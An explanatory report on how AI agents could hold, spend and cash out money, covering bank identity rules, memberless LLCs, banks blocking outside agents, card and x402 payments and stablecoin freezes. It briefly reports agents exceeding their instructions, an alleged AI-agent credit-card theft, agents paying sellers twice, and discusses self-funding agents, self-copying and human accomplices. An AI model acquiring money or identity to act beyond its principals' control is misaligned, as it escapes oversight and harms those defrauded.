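Every US bank must have a written programme for identifying its customers, according to FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use. Before the bank opens an account, it normally has to collect these facts, which eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, lists:

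- the customer's name;
- a date of birth, if the customer is an individual;
- an address, which for a company must be a physical location such as its main place of business;
- an identification number, which for Americans and US companies is a taxpayer number and for foreigners can be a passport number.

An agent could give a name, but it has no date of birth or government-issued identification number. The address of the data centre where it runs belongs to another business.

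The bank must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can look at a document, such as a driving licence or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's answers with a credit bureau's records, which helps online banks open accounts in minutes. If the check fails, the bank needs rules for refusing the account, limiting it while the checks continue, or closing it.

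Regulators are adapting identity checks to digital documents. The *2026 bulletins* (2026) of the OCC, which regulates US national banks, include a September set of answers about verifiable digital credentials, which are digitally signed proofs of facts about somebody, such as a name or date of birth. Software could present a credential for its principal, but the credential would still identify the principal.

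Because people can hide behind a company, banks have had to identify certain individuals behind most companies since 2018. These are every individual who owns at least 25%, plus one with significant responsibility for running the business. If five friends own 20% each, none of them has to be identified as an owner, but the company still has to name a human manager. To get its taxpayer number, the company must also give the US tax authority the name of an individual who controls it.

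In March 2025, the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their owners to its financial crime bureau, which makes the bank's own check of who owns a company more important.

Checks continue after the account opens. The bank works out how the customer is likely to use the account and watches for transactions that don't fit. It generally has to report suspicious activity of $5,000 or more to the government, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Suppose a designer tells the bank she expects a few client payments a month, and her agent then makes 3,000 small transfers a day. The bank's software would probably flag the account even if every transfer was legitimate.

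The United Kingdom and the European Union have similar rules. A UK bank looks for individuals who own or control more than 25% of a company, and if it can't find any, it has to identify the senior manager instead. Every UK company must also have at least one human director. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with the companies register, so a person has to pass an identity check before the company can apply to a bank. EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account, but only if they are consumers, which it defines as natural persons, meaning human beings.

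### Why software can't be the customer

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Companies qualify because legislatures passed laws that let people create them. No US law makes software a legal person.

Under US identity rules, if someone opens an account for a child who lacks legal capacity, or for a civic club that isn't a legal person, the bank treats the individual who opens it as the customer. By analogy, a bank opening an account for an AI agent would have to identify the human who asked for it.

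Software can still form binding contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to do so without any human reviewing the contract. But the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A legal agent must be a person, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense.

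If a business customer refuses to pay for an agent's work, the agent's principal can sue but the agent can't, and any money a court awards belongs to the principal.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks that software might get around this without any new law. He set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in later work. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a legal person whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves. Bayern's argument goes like this:

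1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers money and other property to the company, possibly including the software itself.
4. The person resigns as a member, which leaves the company with no members at all.

The software still isn't a legal person, but the company is, so the company can own money and make contracts. Nobody has an owner's usual rights to overrule the software's decisions. Bayern concludes that the software would, in practice, have many of a person's powers.

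The fourth step is the doubtful one because, under a model LLC law that many states have copied, a company must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can replace, since it isn't on the model law's list of rules that members can't change. His fallback is for two LLCs to each become the other's only member, so that both have a member and neither has a human owner.

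In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejects this reading of the statutes. The 90 days are obviously meant to give heirs time to take over if a sole owner dies, so a judge could well decide that legislators who allowed this short gap didn't mean to allow companies with no owners for ever. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies run by software are possible, but is alarmed because criminals could use them. He doubts that states would stop such companies, since states compete for registration fees.

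Even if Bayern is right about company law, the company would have trouble with a bank. It has no owners to identify, but the bank still needs the name of one individual who runs it. The founder could open the account before leaving, but the bank's records would then be out of date, and the company would have 60 days to tell the tax authority who its new responsible individual is. If it appointed a human manager to satisfy both the bank and the tax authority, that manager could give the bank instructions that the software never approved. The company would also have no members to sue a disloyal manager, as members normally would.

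A memberless company therefore looks more useful for owning a cryptocurrency wallet than for holding a bank account. The software could control a wallet without the company, but the company would give the wallet a legal owner that could rent a server or go to court.

Several US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. These laws stop a judge from declaring that an agent owns its earnings. They probably don't affect Bayern's scheme, in which the legal person is an ordinary company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to affecting it, because the bill would bar AI systems from managing companies as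 well as owning property.

### Four firms shut out outside agents

When an agent uses its principal's account, the bank only has to decide whether software may act for its customer, not whether the agent is a legal person.

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Fortune, 2026). Within a week, Bank of America, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab described similar restrictions (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Meta had launched Muse, an assistant that can pay through a digital wallet called Link, in September (International Business Times, *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*, 2026).

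None of the four cut agents off completely:

| Firm | What outside agents may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Receive data that customers share through approved services | Log in with a customer's password or act on the account |
| Citigroup | Read limited account information through certain approved services | Log in or carry out transactions |
| Bank of America | Read balances through authorised connections | Move deposits on their own |
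| Charles Schwab | Trade through connections that Schwab controls | Log in as the customer or move money |

The approved services belong to "open banking", in which customers let their bank share account data with another company without giving that company their password. Schwab allows more than the banks do. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told investors that some clients already trade through language models, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). Schwab is stricter with Anthropic's service for financial advisers, which can only read data.

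Wurster also gave one of the few figures for how often agents try to log in. Schwab might see a particular agent try 30 to 50 times a week, and blocks it. That is very few attempts for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster takes it as a sign that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. The count leaves out any agent that Schwab's software mistakes for a person.

### Safety, blame and cheap deposits

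The main reason the firms give publicly is safety. Dimon warned of rogue agents that could number in the thousands. There is only limited evidence of agents going too far. Axios reported that some had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

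Hong also mentions a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of those organisations. The campaign is a good reason for banks to improve their security in general, but it is less relevant to a customer's own assistant, which has permission to access the account.

Bank of America is worried that nobody has settled who is liable when an AI agent makes a bad payment. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the bank will keep restricting agents' access to accounts while it works this out, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The bank is also talking to agent providers about how customers can trace money that an agent has moved.

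US banks must generally refund consumers for electronic transfers they didn't authorise. The exception is when the consumer gave another person access to the account and that person made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear whether this exception covers transfers made by an AI agent, because an agent isn't a person. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access, or treat the agent as a tool and its transfers as the consumer's own. It might also find that a transfer was unauthorised because the agent ignored its instructions, in which case the bank would have to refund the consumer.

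Banks would also lose money if agents found customers better interest rates. In a report that Albu cites, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that an agent could automatically move spare cash from the average US current account, which pays 0.1% interest, to one that pays between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

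A customer with $10,000 in such an account would earn $390 more a year by moving the money to one that pays 4%. An agent with read-only access can point this out, but the customer has to open the new account and make the transfer, and many people never do. The restriction therefore protects banks from losing deposits as well as from fraud. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own service to move customers' spare cash.

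The safety concerns may not be a pretext. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, and some officials think the law needs to be clearer on how customers authorise software to act for them. Schwab's policy also suggests that a firm can treat the risks of trades and transfers separately, since a bad transfer, unlike a bad trade, can send money out of the customer's account. Scalable Capital, a German bank, set nearly the same limits in August 2026. It lets AI models place trades that the customer approves, but not make payments or withdraw money.

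Robinhood's agent accounts show that some firms will accept more risk, but their customers are also responsible for what the agents do.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

In November, several banks changed their terms to put more of the losses on customers. Citi now treats anything an authorised outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent is hacked, according to 송's South Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). The article lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks making similar changes, with Wells Fargo's terms due to take effect on 24 November. Citi's new agreement also cautions customers against using such agents, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

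Courts may not enforce such terms, because federal law doesn't let consumers sign away their protection against unauthorised transfers. A bank that refused a refund after a hack could therefore lose in court. Lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts (PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026)).

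Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, made the opposite choice in September 2026 with its "Account for Agent", a business account that an AI agent can use to move money within set permissions. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can step in. Ant promises to cover the whole loss if the agent follows a malicious prompt or misreads an instruction, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

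The article's title goes too far if "own" means legal ownership, because the customer is a business, which can intervene at any time. Checking an agent's identity here presumably means confirming which software is making the request and which business it works for. This is still an important step beyond lending an agent a password. A separate account limits how much the agent can lose, and a bank that can recognise the agent can give it different permissions from its principal's.

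Ant's guarantee is also evidence about risk, because a company that pays for every such mistake has to believe that mistakes will be rare or small, or that it can catch most of them before the money leaves. If Ant still offers the guarantee in a few years, other banks will find it harder to argue that the risk is unmanageable.

### Permission for each payment

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, has proposed a way for banks to check an agent's actions before money moves. It published the design in July 2026 with eight companies, including Ant, Circle, Visa and JPMorgan, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). The system has four parts: an identity layer that confirms what the agent is and what it may do, a store of the rules that apply to it, an engine that compares each proposed action with those rules, and a log of every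 decision.

Each action then has one of four outcomes. Suppose a shop lets its agent pay suppliers. The system might pay a $40 invoice from a regular supplier automatically, pay one for $400 but flag it for review, hold one for $4,000 until the owner approves it, and block payments to anyone who isn't on the supplier list.

This would meet several of the banks' objections, because the log would record who authorised what and a human could approve large payments. It wouldn't settle who pays for a mistake that the rules allowed, such as a $40 payment for goods nobody ordered. Banks don't have to follow the proposal. JPMorgan helped develop it but still blocks outside agents, perhaps because a bank can only apply rules like these to agents that identify themselves.

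Meta is working on that problem with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Hong reports that their planned standard, Poppy, would let a personal agent tell a business that it is an AI and show that it has the customer's permission. An agent that isn't acting for a customer would have no such permission.

### Earners who can't use their own names

An agent might try to pass as a human customer. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that AI models had trouble with identity checks. This is weak evidence about current models, because the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is far behind today's.

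Better evidence about earning under a false identity comes from people. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers into remote jobs with foreign companies, many in the United States. Like an AI agent, these workers can do the work but can't be paid under their own names, because sanctions make it illegal for US companies to hire them.

A United Nations expert panel reported in 2024 that these workers bring in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year, and the US Treasury has since put the 2024 total at nearly $800 million. US agencies warned in 2022 that some workers earned more than $300,000 a year. Because the income is hidden, these estimates could be far off, but prosecutors have traced enough of the money to show that the business is large.

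The court cases also show how much the workers relied on people in the United States. Christina Chapman, of Arizona, helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies in a scheme that used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a federal court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five more helpers, four Americans and a Ukrainian, whose schemes had affected more than 136 US companies.

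Companies evidently paid large sums to North Korean workers whose real identities they didn't know, so identity checks don't reliably keep out a determined group. But these workers had a government's support and, as humans, could attend job interviews. They also needed accomplices whom the US could prosecute. An agent that relied on such helpers could lose its income if the police found one of them.

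### What a willing human changes

If somebody is openly willing to be an agent's principal, the agent doesn't need a criminal accomplice. The principal can open an account in their own name, or form a company and open one in the company's name. Wyoming, for example, charges about $100 to register an LLC and $60 a year to keep it, which is little compared with the cost of running a model. The bank needs to identify only one person, who can be both the company's owner and its manager.

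The agent's profits count as the principal's income, or their company's, so the principal owes tax on them. If an agent made $1,700 a year from freelance work, the top of the range estimated earlier, a self-employed American would owe about $240 in self-employment tax before any income tax. Spending an hour a month overseeing the agent, at $30 an hour, would cost the principal another $360 a year. The principal also has to answer the bank's questions, and may have to pay if the agent cheats a customer.

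A bank may refuse an agent's instructions even when the account holder is willing to let the agent make payments. A JPMorgan customer can let an agent earn money, prepare invoices and recommend payments, but has to send each payment personally. That would be manageable for ten payments a month but impractical for thousands. A principal who wants the agent to pay on its own must use a firm that allows it, such as Ant, or keep the money in tokens.

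The agent's claim to the money is also weak. Suppose a principal promises that an agent may keep everything it earns, and the agent builds up $50,000 in the principal's account. The principal can change their mind and spend it, and the agent can't sue. If the principal dies, the money goes to their heirs, and if the principal goes bankrupt, it goes to their creditors. Holding the money in a company would keep it separate from the principal's personal debts, but the principal would still own the company.

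If each copy of an agent needed its own verified freelance profile and bank account, an agent that copied itself a thousand times would have to find a thousand people to pass the identity checks. One principal with one company could instead run all the copies through a single account, as long as the bank allows the activity and no platform limits how much one customer can do.

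## How agents pay, and what their money can buy

An agent that can't open a bank account can still pay for things online. Its principal can give it a card credential with limits, or it can send stablecoins from a wallet. Headline figures greatly overstate how much agents buy in these ways. Large suppliers of AI models and computing still prefer customers with a name and a card.

### A card payment with limits

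Card systems are designed for a person who is present at the checkout, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets industry standards for signing in online. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that an agent can prove its principal authorised a purchase. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which covers purchases an agent makes while its principal is away.

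The proof is a "mandate", a message that the principal signs digitally. Suppose a shopkeeper wants her agent to buy a $20 market report on candles. With a card, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The shopkeeper signs a mandate that lets the agent spend up to $25 with one research firm before Friday.
2. The agent picks the report and goes to the checkout, where the firm signs a statement of the item and price.
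3. The agent finds the mandate that covers this offer and uses it to authorise the payment.
4. The card network and the bank that issued the card check the charge against the limits. They should decline a charge of $30 or one from another seller.
5. The firm delivers the report, and signed receipts record the purchase and the payment.

Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* points out that AP2 records approval but doesn't move the money. The purchase can therefore be paid for by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

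For cards, Visa and Mastercard supply tokens that stand in for the card number. Both announced schemes in April 2025, Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, that tie such a token to an agent and to limits the customer has set. In June 2026, Visa partnered with OpenAI to allow these payments within OpenAI's models, and Mastercard promoted a framework for payments between machines, as Pizzolato (2026) reports in *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*

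At a typical US online card fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, the research firm pays $0.88 and keeps $19.12. The card network approves the charge within seconds, but the firm usually waits one to three working days for the money.

### A stablecoin payment inside a web request

When software asks a website for a page or a piece of data, the site replies with a code, such as 404 for "not found". In the 1990s, the web's designers reserved code 402 for "Payment Required", but it had no standard use until Coinbase built a payment system on it, x402, in May 2025. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe how it works. Applied to the same report:

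1. The agent requests the report from the research firm's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price of $20 and the payment terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move $20, usually in USDC, from its wallet to the firm's.
4. A "facilitator", a company that handles the blockchain side, submits the authorisation and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the report.

The agent needs no account with the seller, no password and no human approval. The exchange takes about a second, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

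| | Card with a mandate | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on a $20 report | $0.88, paid by the seller | About $0.003, normally paid by the facilitator |
| Fee on a 5-cent data query | $0.30 | About $0.003 |
| When the seller has the money | One to three working days | About a second |
| How the buyer can get it back | Refund or card dispute | Refund from the seller |

The x402 fee in the table is an average from Ling and colleagues' data, in which 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583 in network fees. The saving on the $20 report is useful but not decisive. The card fee on a 5-cent query would be six times the price, so a seller who took cards would have to bundle hundreds of queries into one bill.

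Agents can also bundle payments. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo designed, lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many tiny payments without recording each one on a blockchain. Visa has contributed a version for cards, according to the data company Dune.

### Who pays for a mistake

If the research firm takes the shopkeeper's card payment and never sends the report, she can dispute the charge and will probably get her money back. If the agent misunderstands her and buys a $20 report on candlestick charts, the mandate is evidence against her, because it shows she authorised a $20 purchase from that firm. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but card rules and the law still determine who pays.

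The law is least clear when someone deceives the agent. In the United States, a cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit card use, but as with bank transfers, it is unclear whether a deceived agent's purchase would count as unauthorised.

When an x402 payment goes wrong, the agent's side normally bears the loss, because only the seller can send the money back. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how well agents look after money by matching their blockchain payments against sellers' quotes and deliveries. All 12 agent set-ups passed a company valuation task, and all made the same four purchases. But when sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 encounters.

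At that rate, a seller who tried the trick on every customer would increase its sales by 48%. The principal might never notice, because an agent that pays twice for a company's accounts can still value the company correctly. To catch the extra payment, someone has to check the payment record as well as the answer.

An escrow can reduce this risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one in which the x402 payment goes into a shared smart contract that later releases the money to the seller. Coinbase built a separate escrow system for merchants, and Bitquery found only 70 refunds among about 168,000 payments completed through it in August 2026. Buyers may have been satisfied, or their software may not have reported problems.

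Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has added budget and time limits to agents' payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* proposes using a smart contract to enforce a signed mandate, such as permission to buy up to three units at $100 each from one vendor before a set date. The contract would reject payment for a fourth unit, but it couldn't check whether the first three worked.

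### What 137 million payments amount to

By the third quarter of 2026, the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the total was about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that more than 87% of payments were for less than 10 cents.

Payment counts are easy to inflate. The facilitator covers the fee, and one operator can own both the wallets that pay and the wallets that receive. Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, 136.7 million in all, and traced where the wallets' money came from and went. They found that:

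- 21.2% were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed loop;
- 63.8% went between linked wallets, for instance wallets that the same funder had supplied;
- 15.0% reached somebody outside any group of wallets that the team could identify.

In one case, a funder distributed $10,000 among 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the funder, so the same dollars must have circulated dozens of times.

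In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, tried to isolate payments by AI agents. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value appeared to come from agents, depending on how strict the test was.

| What is counted | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
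| All identified x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 | $52.7 million | Hodge |
| The same, after removing likely non-commercial payments | $25.6 million | Hodge |
| Payments on Base over 280 days that weren't provably fictitious | $20.3 million | Ling and colleagues |
| Payments on Base to somebody outside the payer's group | $12.8 million | Ling and colleagues |
| Payments that appear to come from agents | $154,000 to $1.9 million | Hodge's percentages |
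| Payments on Base from outside the seller's group to a service in Coinbase's catalogue | $187,861 | Ling and colleagues |

The value of agents' purchases is therefore very uncertain, but probably much closer to $1 million than to $50 million. The low estimates may miss some real purchases. A company that keeps accounts for many customers' agents could look like an operator paying itself, and some real sellers don't appear in the catalogue. Hodge's tests also classify a wallet as a script if it always pays the same price, although an agent might well use one service repeatedly.

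Varied prices don't prove that an agent is shopping either. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Bitquery's total of $2.6 billion for August 2026 also includes bridges, which move money between blockchains, and one bridge accounted for 88% of it. Excluding the two largest payment loops leaves about 2.2 million small payments a month.

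Grigera Naón reports that the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025, and that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received more money within 30 days. These figures could mean that developers use agents for regular work, but somebody running a payment loop would also have to keep refilling its wallets.

An agent can earn money by selling through x402, but most sellers have earned little so far. The median seller on Base received $2.50 in August, according to Bitquery, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August. But of the 95 sellers that took at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading the following month. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) traced $32,900 in 30 days to 1,521 sellers, an average of about $22 each, excluding payments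 the site couldn't match to a listed seller.

### Shopping with Muse

Meta's launch of Muse in September 2026 brought card payments by agents to ordinary shoppers in the United States. Muse pays through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Once the user connects their Link account, Muse can look for a product even after the user closes the app. Before buying, it asks the user to approve the total. According to Stripe, Muse pays with the user's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link, and elsewhere it gets a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase.

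Muse never sees the user's card number. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine and can allow Muse's actions, block them or refer them to the user. Muse can carry out some lower-risk tasks without asking again because, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives know that people may stop reading the requests if they must approve every small step.

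When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November, Muse still required approval for each purchase, even if the user had already connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026)). This may change, at least on Stripe's side. Hill says in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents can act without further approval.

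Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists free cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, along with a return guarantee on eligible purchases. The guarantee would help if Muse ordered the wrong lamp, but not if it booked the wrong flight.

Shops can still refuse an agent that has a valid card. Amazon has blocked Muse from its website, while Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has opened its checkout to the agent, as Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*. Link has more than 300 million users who could connect an agent, but that figure doesn't measure how many purchases agents have made.

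### Permission to spend, or money to keep

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company's agents may need only permission to spend the company's money, not money of their own. The finance department can keep the money in one place and decide how much each agent may spend, on what and with whom. If the company instead gave 1,000 agents $100 each, it would have to track and protect 1,000 wallets holding $100,000 in total.

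In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) makes a similar case for "bounded autonomy", arguing that the economic value comes from increasing the number of things people can safely delegate rather than from making agents as free as possible. An agent that can spend $50 on approved data may be more useful than one with unlimited access to money, because its principal will let it work unattended.

Supporters of independent wallets reply that permission works only if somebody can give it and companies agree to honour it. Gong partly agrees, because software can already deal directly from a wallet in decentralised finance, where smart contracts provide financial services. The research arm of Galaxy, a cryptocurrency investment firm, expects x402 and similar standards to enable mass adoption of agents that pay by blockchain. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Grigera Naón that commerce between AI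 systems needs the speed and low cost of blockchain payments.

Low cost is a good reason to use stablecoins, but not a reason for agents to have their own money. Grigera Naón describes the usual arrangement as an allowance, in which a developer puts stablecoins in a wallet and the agent spends them. This is also permissioned funding, limited by the wallet's balance, so a $10 allowance caps the loss at $10 even if every other control fails.

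The two sides disagree mainly about agents that have no principal, or whose principal might withdraw support. A company has little reason to want such an agent, but a self-funding agent would benefit from money that no principal can cut off.

### Models, servers, data and people

| What the agent buys | Does the seller take tokens? | Does the seller check identity? |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a large developer | Usually not | Account and card, sometimes an identity document |
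| A model sold through x402 | Yes | Usually not |
| A server from a large cloud company | Usually not | Account, card and often a phone number |
| A server from a token-based marketplace | Yes | Often not |
| Data and search results | Increasingly | Not if sold per request |
| A freelancer on a large platform | Usually not | Account and payment method, sometimes an identity document |
| A person for an errand | On some sites | Varies by site |

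**Models.** Agents spent more through x402 on access to AI models than on any other category in the Chainalysis data, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). An answer might cost $0.02 and a piece of code $0.08. At $0.02 each, the online shop's monthly profit of $56, calculated earlier, would buy 2,800 answers.

Buying model access directly from a large developer can be harder. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted some of its advanced models, and one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An agent could avoid the check by buying from a reseller, or by running a downloadable model if it had a powerful enough computer.

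**Computing.** An agent that uses somebody else's model needs only a small server, which can cost less than $10 a month, but one that runs a large model itself needs expensive graphics processors. The big cloud companies expect a customer account with a payment card attached, so a delegated credential works better with them than a token wallet. Akash, a marketplace for spare server capacity, lets customers pay from a cryptocurrency wallet.

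Governments could close this route. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, partly because of concerns about who was training powerful AI models. Under a rule like this, an agent would have to identify its principal before renting a server, even if the cloud company accepted tokens.

Software services are the easiest purchase for an agent with only a wallet. Dune sells database queries to agents at $0.05 per credit without requiring an account. Agents can also use x402 to buy web searches or automated security checks of their code. Sellers outside this market may become easier to pay too, since Stripe now lets US merchants accept stablecoins, according to Payments Dive, but a shop can still require a name and address.

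The supply of services that agents can pay for is smaller than it looks. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services that took x402 payments on Base, but Ling and colleagues found that these services used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. When the team contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 52% returned a working request for payment.

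**Other agents.** An agent can also pay another agent for a job. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* lists about 413,600 such jobs on Base and about $1 million in payments between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average price was about $2.40. That might buy a short analysis, but not one of the $200 projects typical of the Remote Labor Index.

**Hiring people.** An agent can use its principal's card to hire a freelancer through an ordinary platform, and can write the brief and review the files itself. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents book people for physical errands, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and supports payment in stablecoins. The site advertises how many people have registered, but registering takes little effort, and the figure doesn't show how many have finished a paid errand.

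Even a modest number of people willing to help would make up for much of an agent's lack of a body. They could inspect stock or sign for a delivery.

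## Cashing out, freezing and seizure

AI agents can pay some suppliers in tokens, but landlords, tax offices and most large companies want bank money. Converting tokens into bank money requires an identifiable person and the cooperation of at least two firms. An agent that keeps its money in stablecoins doesn't need those firms, but the issuer can still freeze the tokens. In October 2026, issuers froze more than a third of what thieves took from the exchange Binance. Bybit, an exchange that lost mostly ether in 2025, has recovered about 3% of its losses. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it.

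### From a wallet to a bank account

Suppose an agent has earned $5,000 in USDC by selling data, and its principal wants the money in the bank. The usual off-ramp is a cryptocurrency exchange:

1. The principal opens an account at the exchange and passes an identity check.
2. The agent sends the $5,000 from its wallet to the exchange's deposit address for that account.
3. The exchange works out who sent the tokens and screens their history on the blockchain.
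4. The exchange buys the tokens, deducts a fee and sends the dollars to the principal's bank.
5. The bank checks whether the payment fits what it knows about the customer, and may ask where the money came from.

The agent controls the money only until the second step, after which the exchange has the tokens and can hold them while it asks questions. The principal can answer quickly if the agent has matched every payment to an invoice, but otherwise may have to explain 100,000 five-cent payments from strangers.

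Exchanges' checks are far from perfect. An identity check, for example, can establish who a customer is without revealing what the money is for. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian money launderer who specialised in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX. It also found that an address the US Treasury had linked to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel received more than $700,000, nearly all its funding, from accounts at Coinbase.

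### Names that travel with a transfer

When one financial firm sends money to another, it often has to send the payer's and recipient's details as well. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this "travel rule" to cryptocurrency firms in 2019. The US rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, while the EU's has covered cryptocurrency transfers of any size since December 2024.

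In 2020, US regulators proposed lowering the threshold for cross-border payments to $250 and explicitly including cryptocurrency in the rule. FinCEN has since withdrawn the plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

The travel rule applies to firms, so it doesn't cover payments from one self-custody wallet to another. When tokens go from a self-custody wallet to an exchange, no firm on the sending side can supply the required details, so the exchange has to ask its own customer. For transfers above €1,000, EU exchanges must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet. The customer might prove this by signing a message with the private key. If the customer is an agent's principal and only the agent has the key, the agent has to sign, and the principal is vouching for a wallet they can't access themselves.

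### Following tokens from wallet to wallet

Analytics firms label many blockchain addresses, such as those of known exchanges. When suspicious tokens reach one of these exchanges, police can ask it who owns the account that received them.

Tracing gets harder when a wallet mixes money from several sources. Suppose a wallet receives $1,000 of stolen USDC, then $9,000 from honest customers, and then pays somebody $2,000. An analyst who treats the money as evenly mixed will count 10% of the payment, or $200, as stolen. One who assumes the first money in is the first out will count $1,000. Two exchanges could reach different conclusions about the same deposit as a result.

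Honest agents could have their funds frozen, because an ordinary wallet can't refuse incoming tokens. In *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, Daodu (2026) reports that some of the wallets frozen after that theft didn't belong to the hackers, and warns that contact with tainted funds can lead to a freeze. An agent that sells data to thousands of strangers is more likely to receive such funds than a person who gets one salary.

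### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The contract also contains a list of blocked addresses, which the issuer can change. It rejects any payment from an address on the list, even if the payment has a valid signature.

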